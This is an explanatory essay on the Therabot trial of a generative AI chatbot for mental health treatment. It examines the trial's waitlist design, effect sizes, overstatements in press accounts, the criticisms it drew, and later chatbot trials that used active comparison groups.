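# Criticisms of the Therabot Trial and the Limits Its Authors Acknowledged

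## What the Therabot trial did and what it reported

Therabot is a chatbot for mental health treatment that a team at Dartmouth College, led by clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and psychiatrist Michael Heinz, has been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) published its first trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, with Heinz as first author and Jacobson as senior author. Over eight weeks, adults who had Therabot on their phones reported larger drops in depression, anxiety and worry about weight than adults who were still waiting for it. Jacobson told Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*, that no earlier randomized trial had tested a therapy chatbot driven entirely by generative AI, meaning a language model that composes each reply afresh. Most earlier therapy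 chatbots followed decision trees that programmers had written in advance.

Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, not to the public, and that two commercial products with the same name had no connection to Dartmouth.

Heinz told the newspaper that his team had trained its own model "from scratch". The 2025 paper describes the more common method of fine-tuning, in which developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and train it further on a small specialized collection. The starting models were Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 such systems by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Both are openly available general-purpose models. The specialized collection consisted of invented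 conversations between a therapist and a patient in the style of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist were on the team that developed these dialogues, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*.

Therabot looks like an ordinary text chat. Users can write whenever they want or respond to a notification. The software sends each new message, along with the earlier conversation and a set of standing instructions, to a language model, which writes the reply. A second model screens messages for signs of crisis, and if it finds any, the app offers a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. During the trial, staff also read Therabot's messages after users had received them.

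### How the trial ran

The team recruited participants through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Jacobson and Heinz work. Respondents filled in online screening questionnaires and had to score above the threshold for at least one of major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder (persistent worry that is hard to control), or a high risk of a feeding or eating disorder. According to a copy of the trial's public registration at Syfrah (2023), the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality and people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

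That left 210 adults. The Mental Elf, a British research blog, reviewed the full paper in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The review lists 142 participants with depression, 116 with generalized anxiety and 89 at high risk of an eating disorder. These add up to 347 because many participants had more than one problem.

The researchers sorted participants into three groups by main problem, then randomly assigned people within each group to Therabot or a waitlist. In total, 106 people got Therabot and 104 went on the waitlist. Randomization matters because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. They may be more hopeful, for example, or less ill. Random assignment spreads such differences across the Therabot and waitlist groups, including differences nobody thought to measure, so there are few explanations for a later gap between them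 other than how the researchers treated them.

The Therabot trial used a waitlist control group, which received only questionnaires from the researchers during the study and got the treatment after eight weeks. This design compares people who have the treatment with people who don't. In a trial with an active comparator, the comparison group also gets something to use, and the question is whether the treatment does better than that alternative. For example, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or a group that only filled in assessments. The Therabot trial had no arm like the ChatGPT one.

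Enrollment opened on March 11, 2024. For the first four weeks, the prompted phase, the app reminded the Therabot group every day to use it. The reminders then stopped, but the group could still use the app for the next four weeks if they wished. Both groups answered the questionnaires at the start, at week 4 and at week 8. The registration lists May 18, 2024 as the date the main outcomes were last measured.

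There were three of those, one for each problem:

- The PHQ-9 measures depression. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, and gives a total between 0 and 27.
- The GAD-Q-IV covers the symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder.
- The Weight Concerns Scale runs from 0 to 100 and asks about fear of gaining weight and the importance a person attaches to it. It forms part of a longer eating-disorder screen from Stanford and Washington University, the SWED.

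A higher score is worse on all three measures, and participants rated themselves knowing whether they had the app. When Dartmouth registered the trial in August 2023, the plan named a different eating-disorder questionnaire, the EDE-QS, as the early version of the record in trials.co's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (2023) shows. The record as last updated in June 2025 lists the SWED instead, and neither version explains the change. The SWED was already one of the screening tools in 2023, so the researchers may have switched only to avoid asking people to fill in two similar forms.

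The plan assigned each questionnaire to the cohort with the matching problem, so the depression cohort, for example, would fill in the depression form. Under that plan, no single result would be based on all 210 people.

### What the researchers found

Both groups improved, but the Therabot group improved more. Its average PHQ-9 score fell by 6.13 points in four weeks, compared with 2.63 in the waitlist group. By week 8, the scores had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, respectively. The gap between the groups therefore grew very slightly, from 3.5 points to 3.7, after the daily reminders stopped.

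As a rule of thumb, clinicians consider a drop of 5 or more points on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, a change that matters to the patient. The other two questionnaires have no such threshold, so effect size is more useful for them. The effect size used here, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around their average. A d of 0 means no difference. By convention, 0.8 or more is large, though how much a large d means when the comparison group is a waitlist is a separate question. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average treated person did better than about 79% of the comparison group.

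| Questionnaire | Figure | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | Mean change, Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | Mean change, waitlist | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| GAD-Q-IV (anxiety) | Effect size d (95% confidence interval) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight Concerns Scale | Effect size d (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

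The confidence intervals in brackets show, roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data. For anxiety at week 4, the range runs from a modest effect to a very large one. For weight concerns at week 8, the lower end is 0.07, which is almost no effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that people with Therabot did better on these measures than people without it, but much weaker evidence of how much better they did.

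Averages also hide a good deal of variation between people. The PHQ-9 changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points in each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve, something like one in six people in the Therabot group had no improvement by week 4 or got worse, against one in three on the waitlist. (That is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic from the published averages, not a count of actual participants.)

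About 95% of the Therabot group used the app at least once, and those who did spent 6.18 hours on it on average, which Jacobson compared to about eight therapy sessions. They sent a mean of 260 messages, with individual totals from 1 to 1,557. The average user was active on 24 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reported this as 24 days of the month, which would be close to daily use, but the average can't refer to four weeks alone because the highest individual count was 60 days. Over the full eight weeks of access, the average comes to three days a week, which is still a lot for a mental health app, since people tend to abandon them.

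Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out, which is a strength because when many people leave a trial, those who stay are often the ones who were improving anyway.

The researchers also asked Therabot users about the therapeutic alliance, the collaborative bond between patient and therapist, using a questionnaire normally filled in by patients of human therapists. The mean score was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues judged comparable to scores from psychotherapy outpatients. On a scale of 1 to 7, users rated the app 6.42 for ease of use, 5.30 for overall satisfaction and 4.90 for similarity to a real therapist. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot wrote.

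### Where the press account differs from the paper

Many readers first heard of the trial from Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. It described a trial of 106 people "diagnosed with major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, or an eating disorder", but nearly every part of that description is inaccurate.

The trial randomized 210 people, of whom 106 were in the Therabot group. The announcement mentioned the other 104 further down, as a control group that the researchers "also tracked". Participants did not need a diagnosis to enter. They reported their own symptoms on questionnaires and qualified by their scores. A high PHQ-9 score makes depression likely, but a diagnosis normally takes a clinician who asks about history, rules out other causes and judges how far the symptoms disrupt a person's life. The third group fits the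 description even less. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* makes clear that its members were at elevated risk and had no established eating disorder.

A later Dartmouth article, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), gives the correct total of 210 participants and describes the third group as high-risk, but it still calls those in the depression and anxiety groups "diagnosed".

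The announcement's best-known numbers are a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These compare the Therabot group with itself at the start of the trial, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. By week 8, the group's average score on the PHQ-9 had fallen 7.93 points, 3.71 more than the waitlist group's. Fierce Healthcare reported the 51% reduction for both week 4 and week 8, but it can't apply to both because the average drop grew by almost two points in between. It also wrongly reported that no participant was taking medication. Around 27% of the sample was receiving some treatment at the time, including 17 people who were getting both medication and psychotherapy.

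### What the authors concluded

Heinz and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned generative chatbots are a feasible way to deliver personalized mental health treatment at scale, but that research with larger clinical samples is needed to confirm how well they work and for whom. In clinical research, "feasible" means only that researchers can deliver a treatment and that people will use it. The trial's usage and dropout figures are strong evidence of this. The symptom scores are evidence of efficacy, which is whether the treatment causes more improvement than a fair comparison, and the authors wanted the larger samples to confirm those results.

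The researchers offered three possible reasons for the result: Therabot drew on established psychotherapies, people could use it at any hour, and generative AI made the conversation open-ended and personal. The trial could not separate the effects of these three features because it compared a single version of the chatbot with a waitlist.

In the university's announcement, Jacobson called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". That comparison relies on results from other studies, because no one in this trial was assigned a human therapist. Heinz, however, said in the same announcement that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. In its summary, their center calls for a trial with an active control and another comparing Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

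Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected in a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, that Therabot's developer ran the study, the comparison group was given no treatment, the main treatment period lasted only four weeks, and the researchers measured symptoms but not the self-understanding and better relationships that people also want from therapy. The Mental Elf also criticized the lack of blinding, the other treatments that some participants were receiving, and a sample in which roughly 60% had a bachelor's degree or more. Olisaeloka and colleagues objected that having staff review every conversation is probably impractical outside a study.

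## The waitlist comparison and what it can show

People's moods change without treatment, and a waitlist group lets researchers account for that. Adults tend to sign up for a depression study when they feel especially bad, so many of them would feel somewhat better two months later even without treatment. Some episodes of depression end on their own. Filling in the same form three times can also slightly change people's answers. All of this affects a waitlist group about as much as a treated group, so researchers can remove it by subtracting the waitlist group's improvement from the treated group's.

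The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, which in the Therabot trial included much more than the therapy. People with the app got daily reminders, could get a reply at any hour and had reason to expect to improve. They also spent about six hours putting their troubles into words, which may help no matter who or what responds. People on the waitlist had none of this, and they had just learned that they would have to wait eight weeks for the app they had signed up to try.

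Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia University psychiatrist who had no part in the study, told Medscape he wondered how much of the gap came from the chatbot and how much from the "negative effect" of being put on a waiting list. Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025) is a copy of the Medscape article. If disappointment at having to wait made people feel worse, or if they put off looking for other help because an app was coming, the trial overstates what Therabot did. It could also understate the effect, since some people on the waitlist may have grown impatient and found a therapist. The published averages don't show which happened more.

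Heinz and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. According to The Mental Elf, they planned for staff to have the same amount of contact with both groups where possible. That would even out the attention people got from researchers, but not the attention they got from the chatbot.

The trial was also unblinded. In a drug trial, patients usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, so hope affects both groups alike. Therabot's participants knew whether they had the app, and they rated their own symptoms. Someone who has enjoyed using an app for a month may rate the same symptoms as slightly less severe. MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Slashdot's *First Trial of Generative AI Therapy Shows It Might Help With Depression* (2025), defended self-report as imperfect but among the best tools available. That's fair, since there is no blood test for depression, but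 researchers can also have clinicians interview participants without knowing who received the treatment. Those ratings would have been a useful check.

### The critics and the authors' reply

Psychiatrists John Torous of Harvard and Andrea Cipriani of Oxford criticized the comparison most bluntly. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (2025), they wrote that "almost anything is superior to a waitlist control" and that such a study can therefore "establish feasibility but not efficacy". They also quoted the editor of *NEJM AI*, who had told the health news site STAT that the trial's impact was perhaps "more like a GPT 1.0 (circa 2018) moment" than a GPT-4 moment. GPT-1, the research model that began the series behind ChatGPT, was important because of the models it led to, though hardly anyone used it.

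An older chatbot trial shows why researchers say "almost anything" can look effective against a waitlist. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, with a group that only received information to read. Anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups. Against a waitlist, Woebot might well have looked like an effective treatment for anxiety.

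Linda Michaels made the same point less technically in the letter to MindSite News, writing that talking about problems usually helps people, "even if they're talking to a friend, a pet, or their journal". The letter's complaint about narrow outcomes is weaker as a criticism of the trial, because a trial that measures only symptoms can still produce correct findings about them. Michaels cited two national surveys by the Psychotherapy Action Network on what people want from therapy, but acknowledged that efficacy studies typically measure symptoms.

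Michaels objects that Therabot's developer ran the study. Developers usually run the first trial of their own treatment, since few other people have a reason to. Random assignment reduces the risk of bias, because the team couldn't steer the more hopeful patients toward the app. But the team was still free to choose the comparison group, the questionnaires and how to describe the results, and critics of this trial object to those choices.

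*NEJM AI* published two letters about the trial, one by Heckman, Markowitz and Heckman and the other by Gratch and Essig. In their reply, the Therabot researchers called their study "an initial trial". Jacobson similarly told Medscape that further trials could eventually compare Therabot directly with live providers.

Torous and Cipriani's verdict is right if efficacy means beating a fair alternative, but it understates the importance of the finding that people did better with Therabot than waiting for it. That finding matters in a country with one mental health provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, a figure that eWEEK attributes to the researchers. For many of those patients, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no care. The trial can't show whether Therabot's training in therapy adds anything to what a person would get from another chatbot or a diary. Torous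 and Cipriani wrote that a therapy chatbot would still be impressive if it only matched a "digital placebo", such as a chatbot that discusses the weather.

### How much of the improvement came from Therabot

The waitlist group didn't have Therabot, but its average self-reported depression score still fell by 4.22 points in eight weeks, which is 53% of the 7.93-point fall in the Therabot group.

This changes the percentages that Dartmouth announced and outlets such as eWEEK repeated. The Medscape article gives the average changes for anxiety and weight concerns, so the same subtraction works for all three conditions. The shares and net reductions in the table are calculated from the published averages, not taken from the paper.

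| Condition | Waitlist change, week 8 | Therabot change, week 8 | Waitlist change as share of Therabot's | Announced reduction | Reduction net of waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −4.22 | −7.93 | 53% | 51% | about 24% |
| Anxiety | −1.11 | −3.18 | 35% | 31% | about 20% |
| Weight concerns | −3.70 | −10.23 | 36% | 19% | about 12% |

The last column assumes that the two groups started with the same average scores and that the announced percentages refer to week 8. If the 51% refers to week 4 instead, the net reduction in depression is about 29%.

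Therabot's net advantage over the waitlist, 3.5 to 3.7 points on the PHQ-9, is still a respectable result. It slightly exceeds the threshold of about 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues use as the smallest difference that matters to patients. It doesn't reach the 5-point threshold mentioned earlier, which the Therabot group passed only relative to its own starting score.

The effect sizes need similar care. For depression, Heinz and colleagues reported a d of 0.845 at week 4 and 0.903 at week 8, which are large by the usual convention. But there is a simpler way to calculate d from the published averages, which is to divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the changes:

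- Week 4: 3.50 / 6.08 ≈ 0.58
- Week 8: 3.71 / 5.96 ≈ 0.62

These effects would normally count as medium. With a d of 0.58, the average Therabot user did better than about 72% of the waitlist group. With a d of 0.845, that share would be about 80%.

The gap between the two sets of numbers is not evidence of an error. The researchers derived their effect sizes from log-odds ratios. An analysis of this kind treats questionnaire scores as ordered steps and asks how much more the odds of scoring below any given step improved in one group than in the other. The answer is an odds ratio (OR), and the standard way to turn it into d is:

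d = ln(OR) × √3 / π ≈ ln(OR) / 1.81

The 1.81 is the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that the method assumes underlies the scores. Reversing the conversion gives an odds ratio of about 4.6 for a d of 0.845 and about 5.1 for a d of 0.903.

Both methods divide a difference by a standard deviation, but they use different standard deviations. The simple method uses the spread of people's actual changes, which includes the noise from giving each person a questionnaire twice. The other uses the spread of an assumed distribution, and models for repeated measurements usually set aside the stable differences between people first. That leaves a smaller spread to divide by, which makes d larger. Neither value is the true one, but comparing the 0.9 from this trial with an effect size that other researchers calculated differently can be misleading.

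### The comparison with human therapists

Campbell's review, *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, compares Therabot's effect sizes with roughly 0.85 for psychotherapy and 0.31 for antidepressants, and concludes that Therabot's exceed those commonly reported for antidepressants. But the antidepressant figure comes from trials against placebo pills. Patients on placebo pills see doctors and expect to get better, so a placebo is much harder to beat than a waitlist. The psychotherapy figure dates from 1980. Campbell also wrote that Therabot's effects on all three conditions grew between week 4 and week 8, but the effects on anxiety and weight concerns shrank. The error apparently arose because the review's table reverses the two weeks for those two conditions.

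Jacobson's comparison with gold-standard therapy has the same weakness. He repeated it to Medscape, calling the effects "huge", and his Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reposted the remark. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) went further and said that a properly trained bot could work as well as human clinicians, or better.

The comparison has some merit, because many trials of human therapy also used waitlists. But the patients in those trials may have been more ill or less keen on technology, and the researchers may have calculated their effect sizes differently. The benchmark also varies between sources. Kuta and colleagues cite a range of 0.11 to 0.61 for psychotherapies for depression, far below Campbell's 0.85, and note that the effect of ordinary ChatGPT in their own trial, 0.44, falls within that range. It seems much more likely that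 comparisons across studies are too crude to establish that anything is as good as psychotherapy than that three weeks of chatting with a general-purpose assistant is about as good.

The finding about therapeutic alliance also relies on an outside sample, since nobody in the trial rated a human therapist. People may mean different things when they give high marks to a therapist and to an app, especially on a questionnaire designed for rating therapists. The result shows that users felt understood and helped more than many people would have predicted for software, but not that this bond affects treatment in the same way as a bond with a human therapist.

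Another difficulty is that chatbot studies often leave out severe or high-risk cases that human therapists are trained to handle, according to *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (2025). The paper argues that developers should either show that chatbots work for a broader range of conditions or present them as tools for managing particular symptoms.

### Trials that gave the other group something to use

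Since the Therabot trial, several teams have run the kind of comparison it lacked. The trial by Kuta and colleagues, published in April 2026, comes closest to testing whether a chatbot needs to provide therapy. The analysis included 147 of its 185 recruits. Over three weeks, 44 people were to have nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, a brief method built around goals and small next steps. Another 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

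PHQ-9 scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire-only group. The 0.19-point difference between the two chatbots is negligible. Therabot's advantage over its waitlist after four weeks was 3.5 points on the same questionnaire. General-purpose ChatGPT's advantage was about 70% as large, in people who hadn't sought treatment and probably had less room to improve.

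That is suggestive, but the trial was too small to settle much. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile advantage for either. The ChatMind result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (P = .046), but only because the team had planned one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given a P value of roughly .09. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

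More than a third of participants also dropped out, even by the higher of the paper's two counts of how many finished (92 in the text and 71 in a table). Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. The questionnaire-only group was in effect another waitlist, since its members got ChatMind afterwards. Comparing the two chatbots directly avoids that problem, although participants still knew which one they had. It isn't a placebo comparison either, because the researchers told the ChatGPT group to treat ChatGPT like a therapy chatbot.

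*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that used a digital workbook as its comparison instead of a waitlist. It randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the workbook or to Limbic Care, a generative AI app. Both taught the same CBT course over six weeks, so the main difference was that people could talk to the app. App users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

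This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the view that Therabot's six hours of average use are a sign that it works. People can like a chatbot and use it a lot without getting better any faster than people with a worksheet. McFadyen and colleagues found stronger improvement in anxiety among users who chose the app's guided sessions, but those users may have been more motivated. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either the app or the workbook helped. Michaels's worry about developers applies here too, since Limbic's researchers took part in the study. But a good comparison group can protect against bias even when the developer runs the trial, and these researchers reported that the app didn't reduce symptoms more, though they had predicted it would.

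Evidence from direct comparisons with people is thinner. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) compared ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, with peer counselors rather than qualified therapists. The researchers chose the group they analyzed after the fact, which they warn may have favored motivated participants and inflated the effects. The design also involved deceiving participants in the human group, which probably made the counselors less effective. Because of these limits, the study is not the head-to-head trial that Jacobson's claim needs.

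A trial with a null result has also drawn comparisons with Therabot. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a study of 400 pregnant people and new parents who got either Rosie, a maternal health chatbot, or a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the two groups' PHQ-9 scores differed by only 0.23 points. However, the median score at the start was 3 out of 27, so most participants had hardly any depression to treat. Rosie was meant to answer questions about maternal health, and users earned 50 cents for each one they asked. The trial is a reason not to expect every helpful chatbot to improve mental health, but it provides little evidence about whether Therabot helps people who are already depressed.

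*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the broadest evidence so far, a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative AI. The pooled effect on depression was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), about a third of even the more modest estimate of Therabot's effect. A stricter statistical method widened the interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant, and generative chatbots had no advantage in therapeutic alliance over other conversational programs. The trials' results varied a good deal, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, so the true average could be higher or lower than 0.21.

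## Who took part, for how long, and whether the result has been repeated

The number of people a trial needs depends on how large an effect it has to detect. For an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, 210 participants are plenty. Chance makes every estimate miss the truth by some amount, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that miss. For two equal groups with N people in total, it is roughly:

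SE ≈ √(4/N + d²/2N)

With 210 people and a true effect of d = 0.8, the standard error is 0.14, so the effect would be more than five standard errors above zero and the trial would almost never miss it. Heinz's team checked beforehand that they would have enough people by using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which researchers generate many artificial trials with an assumed effect and count how often the analysis finds it. Robert Meadows, who reviewed the trial for The Mental Elf, considered the method appropriate, though only as good as its assumptions.

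Detecting an effect is much easier than measuring its size precisely. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, and the trial had fewer than 210 people with each condition. The figures in the table come from applying standard formulas to each group, not from the paper.

| People compared | Margin around a d of 0.8 | Smallest effect detectable in four trials out of five |
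|---|---|---|
| All 210 | ±0.28 | 0.39 |
| 142 with depression | ±0.34 | 0.47 |
| 116 with anxiety | ±0.38 | 0.52 |
| 89 at eating-disorder risk | ±0.43 | 0.59 |

According to the copy of the registration at Syfrah, the eating-disorder cohort was to be given the eating-disorder questionnaire. The published intervals are consistent with separate analyses by cohort. At week 4, the interval for weight concerns is 21% wider than the interval for anxiety (1.11 versus 0.92). If both analyses had included all 210 people, the widths should have been about equal. An analysis of 89 people would be expected to give an interval about 14% wider than an analysis of 116.

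The results for depression, anxiety and weight concerns aren't three independent confirmations, because many participants had more than one condition. Based on the counts, between 69 and 137 of the 210 participants had at least two. If the Therabot group by chance included a few more people who were about to recover anyway, several results could improve at once. But the overlap doesn't make any single comparison unfair, because the researchers screened people before assigning them to a group.

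The weight-concerns result is the least reliable. The trial estimated an effect of 0.63 at week 8, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.18. Because the interval extends about 0.56 either side of the estimate, only an estimate above roughly 0.56 could be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.4, for example, the trial could have reached significance only by overestimating it. This problem is common in small studies and is a good reason to expect a larger study to find a smaller effect.

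A trial comparing Therabot with a fair alternative would need many more people. If Therabot's advantage over another chatbot were 0.21, the average effect on depression in the meta-analysis of generative AI trials, a trial would need about 710 people with depression to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even measuring an effect of 0.8 to within 0.1 would take about 1,660 people.

### Who answered the advertisements

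The researchers planned to recruit through Facebook, Google Ads, Reddit, email lists and MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, according to a copy of the trial's registration at ClinicalTrials.Veeva. But Heinz and colleagues recruited through Meta's advertising. To join, people had to notice an ad, answer questions about their mental health online, like the idea of confiding in an AI, and accept a 50% chance of waiting eight weeks to use it. Many people with depression would have stopped at one of these steps.

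Volunteers for AI therapy are probably unusual. Valley News cites a May 2026 University of New Hampshire survey in which two-thirds of the state's residents said they used AI, but only 4% said they used it for therapy or companionship. Nearly two-thirds expected AI to harm the country over the next decade.

Everyone in both groups had volunteered in the same way, so self-selection doesn't by itself make the comparison between the groups unfair. The 3.7-point advantage on the PHQ-9 is still a reasonable estimate for people like them, but it may not hold for other patients. Suppose Therabot gives that advantage to people who are open to AI and half of it to other patients, and that one patient in three is open to AI. The average advantage across all patients would then be about 2.5 points, even if the trial had no flaws.

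Keen volunteers may also expect more from the app and be more disappointed if they are put on the waitlist. A trial with less eager volunteers might therefore show a smaller difference between the groups, even if the chatbot's conversations were just as useful.

The authors acknowledged that their sample may have leaned toward younger, technologically minded people who were open to AI. Meadows thought they passed over this too quickly and hardly considered socioeconomic status. About 42% of participants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and another 17% had a master's or higher. Meadows argued that because education tends to go with income and status, the sample may also have been better off than average.

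That criticism infers income from education, but it is a good one for this trial in particular. Much of the case for Therabot is that it could help people who can't get a therapist, and well-educated volunteers may not be typical of them. Therapy by text message also probably suits people who find it easy to write about their feelings. The sample was fairly mixed in other respects. About 53% of participants were non-Hispanic white and 60% were women. Meadows also gave the team credit for supporting both iPhones and Android phones, since their owners differ somewhat in age, sex and personality.

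A second Therabot trial could recruit through Meta ads again and still get quite different participants. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, also used Meta ads to recruit for a study of Ash, a different therapy chatbot. Their 299 participants were 82% female and 42 years old on average, and just under half had a bachelor's degree.

### Checking that participants were real

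Online recruitment also attracts people who lie to get into studies, often for the payment. In 2023, Quintiliani and Stein's team discovered that people had used false identities or invented eligibility details to enroll in two linked online trials. In the Ash study, Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 user records and excluded 563, or 31%, as potentially fraudulent.

The Therabot team took steps against duplicate sign-ups and used two-factor authentication, according to The Mental Elf. Otherwise, they "assumed participant identity to be truthful unless we detected irregularities in the data". Two-factor authentication only confirms that someone controls a phone or an account, so it couldn't verify that participants were depressed.

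Imposters probably wouldn't explain Therabot's advantage, because random assignment would spread them across both groups. Someone who exaggerated their symptoms to qualify and later answered honestly would seem to recover with or without the app. This would inflate the improvement in both groups, including the 51% reduction in depression that Dartmouth announced, more than it would inflate the difference between the groups. Imposters who ignored the app would tend to shrink that difference. The Therabot group used the app for an average of six hours, which also makes it unlikely that many of its members were fake.

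### Participants already in treatment

Meadows also objected that the authors said little about the other treatment some participants were receiving. About 27% of participants, or roughly 57 people, were in this group, and most of them had either medication or psychotherapy but not both.

This doesn't invalidate the comparison either, because random assignment should have divided these people fairly evenly, and an antidepressant someone had taken for a year would be unlikely to cause a sudden improvement in one group only. Changes in treatment during the trial are more of a concern. Some people on the waitlist may have found other help, and the chatbot may have encouraged some of its users to start treatment, which would account for part of their improvement.

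About a quarter of participants (57 people) used Therabot in addition to other care, which also affects what the result means for patients. Therabot might work better for someone who can discuss its suggestions with a therapist, or it might add little to what the therapist already provides. Fifty-seven people are too few to answer the question, since their results would have a margin of error of more than half a standard deviation even if they all had the same condition. Heinz and colleagues want future research to consider chatbots as an addition to in-person therapy.

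Excluding these people would have made the result easier to interpret but less realistic, because many people who try a therapy app already take medication. A larger trial could include them and report their results separately.

### What happened after the reminders stopped

The last measurement came only four weeks after the daily reminders ended, and people in the Therabot group could still use the app throughout that time. The trial therefore did not measure how they felt after losing access to it.

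The difference matters because Therabot could help in more than one way. CBT is supposed to teach skills that people keep using, so if Therabot works by teaching them, the benefit should last after people stop using the app. But if people felt better mainly because they had something to talk to at any hour, the benefit might end when they stopped. They might then need the app indefinitely, much as some people stay on antidepressants for years.

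Heinz told Valley News that some users formed a therapeutic alliance with the bot and "were disappointed for the trial to end". The team ends each study with a formal hand-off. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in private practice who was not involved in the project, worried that round-the-clock access could make people dependent on such a tool. Heinz replied that over-dependence also comes up in human therapy. Measuring symptoms for several months after the hand-off would help show how serious a problem dependence is.

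Therabot's advantage on depression scores held steady in the second month, after the reminders stopped, which is somewhat reassuring. However, nearly all of that advantage had appeared in the first month.

In a letter to MindSite News, Linda Michaels objected that the changes people most want from therapy, such as better relationships and self-understanding, are "hard-won gains that come over time". Eight weeks is too short to rule out such gains. But nobody has shown that a longer course of Therabot would produce them, and Heinz and colleagues say more research is needed to find the ideal length of use.

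The authors also acknowledged that the follow-up was short and that longer studies are needed to assess how long Therabot's effects last. Sending out more questionnaires would not have extended the comparison with the waitlist group, because that group got Therabot after eight weeks. AI Analytics' summary of the trial registration lists August 30, 2024 as the end of the study, about 15 weeks after the date for the last main measurement. Any scores from those weeks would have had no untreated group for comparison.

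A waitlist also limits how long the groups can be compared, because researchers can't reasonably ask people with depression to wait a year for help. A trial can run that long if the comparison group gets something else to use. The trial of the maternal health chatbot Rosie, for example, gave its comparison group a children's book club for 12 months.

Results for other chatbots give some reason for caution about how long Therabot's benefits last. Campbell describes pooled results in which chatbots' effect on anxiety was 0.18 at four weeks and 0.24 at eight weeks, but smaller and no longer statistically significant at three months. Their effect on depression had also faded and lost significance by then. The Therabot trial measured outcomes at four and eight weeks, before the pooled effects had faded, so a large effect at week 8 is weak evidence of a large effect at month 6. However, a nonsignificant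 result doesn't prove that the benefit was gone, and Therabot may differ from the chatbots in those studies.

The Ash study looks more encouraging at first. Hull and colleagues followed people for up to 12 months and found that depression scores were 0.93 standard deviations below their starting level at 10 weeks and 0.98 below at 12 months. Only 35% of people used the app at all in the second half of the year, so the improvement apparently didn't require constant use.

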